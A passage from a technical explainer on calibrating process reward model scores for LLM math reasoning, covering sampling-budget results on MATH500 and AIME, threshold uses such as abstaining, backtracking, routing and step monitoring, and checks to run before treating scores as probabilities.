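| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% (23%) | 11.7% | 18.9% (91%) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 80.4% (34%) | 18.3% | 12.2% (97%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% (31%) | 26.7% | 18.0% (96%) |

On MATH500, the calibrated rule used 36% to 77% fewer samples and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. With raw scores, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy had stayed at 22.8%. As intended, the program used about four times as many samples on the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels as on the easiest.

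On AIME the rule saved at most 9% of the samples. Accuracy fell for three generators and rose for the other three, but the set has only 60 questions, so one question changes accuracy by 1.7 points. For R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy fell by 8.7 points even though the rule used 96% of the samples. Removing 4% of the samples is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The standard error of an accuracy near 27% on 60 questions is almost 6 points, and the result with 64 samples is less stable than the rule's, which averages 100 trials per question.

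The rule also gives the largest budget to the questions where success is least likely, a drawback that better calibration makes more visible. Llama-3.2-1B used the full budget on AIME and still solved at most one problem. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a system could decline such questions or pass them to a stronger model.

The results for the other two PRMs show that poor calibration doesn't always limit accuracy. With the raw scores of the Math-Shepherd PRM, the models used about 5.5 samples per MATH500 question. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 84.4% accuracy this way, slightly better than the 83.5% it reached with calibrated scores and 6.7 samples. For the weak Llama-3.2-1B, calibration raised accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3%, but it also raised the number of samples to 41.

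With ReasonEval, which is bad at choosing answers, drawing more samples lowered accuracy. R1-Llama-8B was right 67.3% of the time with one sample, 63.4% when raw scores set N to 5, 61.4% when calibrated scores set N to 13, and 53.0% with all 64 samples. The formula for N accounts only for whether a right answer is among the samples, so a correct estimate of p can't make up for poor selection.

For beam search, the program divides the required number of samples among the prefixes it is keeping. With eight prefixes and a lowest success probability of 0.2255, each prefix gets three possible next steps instead of eight. On MATH500, this method used 40% of the usual budget for R1-Llama-8B and raised accuracy from 70.2% to 85.4%. Each figure comes from a single run. The tests also did not include raw scores, so they don't show how much calibration contributed.

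Ma and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment for ten values of C between 0.5 and 0.999. As C increased, the budget and accuracy both rose steadily with their calibrated distributions but hardly changed with raw scores. With the calibrated distributions, the two strongest generators came close to their best accuracy on MATH500 using about a tenth of the full budget.

Using raw scores lowered accuracy much less in Qiao and colleagues' tests on questions with images. With a maximum of 16 samples, the rule reduced the average accuracy of a standard PRM only from 54.96% to 54.93%, even though the PRM was badly overconfident. These accuracy figures don't show how many samples the rule saved. A PRM trained on success rates may also score few unanswered questions at 0.99 or more, which would keep the program from stopping after one sample.

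### Thresholds for abstaining, backtracking, routing and monitoring

Park and colleagues tested calibrated scores only for setting sampling budgets, but they name several other uses, most of which compare a score with a threshold.

Suppose a system can decline to answer, and it gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 4 for a wrong one and scores 0 for declining. If p is the probability that its answer is right, answering gains p − 4(1 − p) points on average, so it should answer only when p is above 0.8. Applying this threshold to a score requires the score to match the true success rate, at least near 0.8. Unlike the sampling rule, this rule only needs the score to match the average success rate among cases with that score, because the expected gain is linear in p.

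Developers can avoid calibration by choosing the threshold on labelled data. For PRMs with real-valued scores, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* marks a step as wrong if its score falls below the threshold that best separates correct from wrong steps on MATH problems. The scores only need to rank steps well, but the threshold has no meaning outside that use. If one kind of mistake becomes twice as harmful, developers have to use the labelled data again to choose a new threshold, whereas with calibrated probabilities they could calculate it directly.

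A system that decides when to abstain also needs the probability that the answer it would show is correct. Success probability describes a single sampled answer, but users may see the best of 64. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, a single sample is right 23% of the time and the best of 64 is right 48% of the time, so a system that used the single-sample probability would abstain far too often.

A verifier calibrated on random answers may also be miscalibrated on selected ones. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of sampled answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. The verifier gives its top score to every right answer and to 10% of wrong ones. Among random answers with the top score, 91% are right, so the calibrated top score is 0.91. But best-of-64 selects a top-scoring answer for almost every question, so about half of the selected answers are to hard questions, where only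 53% of top-scoring answers are right. Overall, 76% of the selected answers are right.

Backtracking means abandoning the latest steps and continuing from an earlier prefix. In MIT's *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems*, Hao Wang, one of Park's co-authors, describes this as a choice between going further, stopping to revise and returning to the previous step. If both options take the same number of steps, the PRM only needs to rank them correctly. But suppose finishing from the current prefix takes two steps and succeeds 10% of the time, while going back takes six steps and succeeds 60% of the time. Going back yields twice as many successes per step. A PRM that scores the current prefix at 0.4 and the earlier one at 0.8 ranks them correctly, but dividing the scores by the number of steps gives 0.2 for continuing and about 0.13 for going back, which makes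 continuing look better.

Routing sends some questions to a cheaper model and others to a stronger, more expensive one. The choice should depend on the difference between the two models' success probabilities, since the stronger model may also fail on questions the cheaper one gets wrong. An ordinary PRM can't show this difference because it gives both models the same score. Replacing Llama-3.2-1B with Qwen-2.5-7B raises single-sample accuracy by 57 points on MATH500 but by only 8 points on the much harder AIME problems. A router that sent only the hardest questions to the larger model would miss most of the benefit.

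A monitor checks the score after every step and raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. Repeated checks make false alarms more common. If each of 20 checks has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of good solutions will trigger at least one. If the score were the true probability of success, and the monitor stopped each solution when the score first fell below 0.1, at most one in ten of the stopped solutions would have succeeded. An estimate that is calibrated on average doesn't guarantee this, because it is more likely to cross the threshold when it underestimates the true probability.

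### Checks before calling a score a probability

The first step is to write down the event, including the generator and its settings. For example, the event might be "Llama-3.1-8B, sampling at temperature 0.7, reaches the correct final answer from this prefix". "The answer selected from 64 samples is correct" is a different event and needs different labels.

Labels for estimating a generator's success probability have to come from that generator's own rollouts. To estimate how often selected answers are correct, developers should run the whole system and grade the answers it returns. Measuring the success rate in one range of scores to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 380 independent cases. Prefixes from one question aren't independent, so Ma and colleagues kept each question's prefixes together when they split their data into training and test sets.

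Eight rollouts are often too few to distinguish a success probability of 0.05 from one of 0.01, yet the sampling rule gives 90 samples for the first and 459 for the second. With a maximum of 64, the difference doesn't matter because both prefixes get 64 samples, but a system that can draw hundreds of samples needs more rollouts for its low-scoring prefixes.

Scores can be calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated for every subject, so it helps to test calibration separately by subject, difficulty and position in the solution, as well as near any threshold the system will use. A useful baseline for each group is to always predict the group's success rate on the calibration data. A PRM with a worse Brier score than this baseline shouldn't be used to set budgets or thresholds for that group.

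The test data should also include questions that are harder or newer than those in the calibration set, with their own labels. If the scores are wrong by a similar amount everywhere, a new offset may be enough. If the success rate no longer rises with the score, no order-preserving correction will help, and the developers need a process reward model or a calibration method that uses more of the input.

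A new generator requires new rollouts and a new fit, and new sampling settings may too. A change to the prompt, the PRM, the number of samples or the selection rule also requires a new test, because each can change how often answers with a given score are right.
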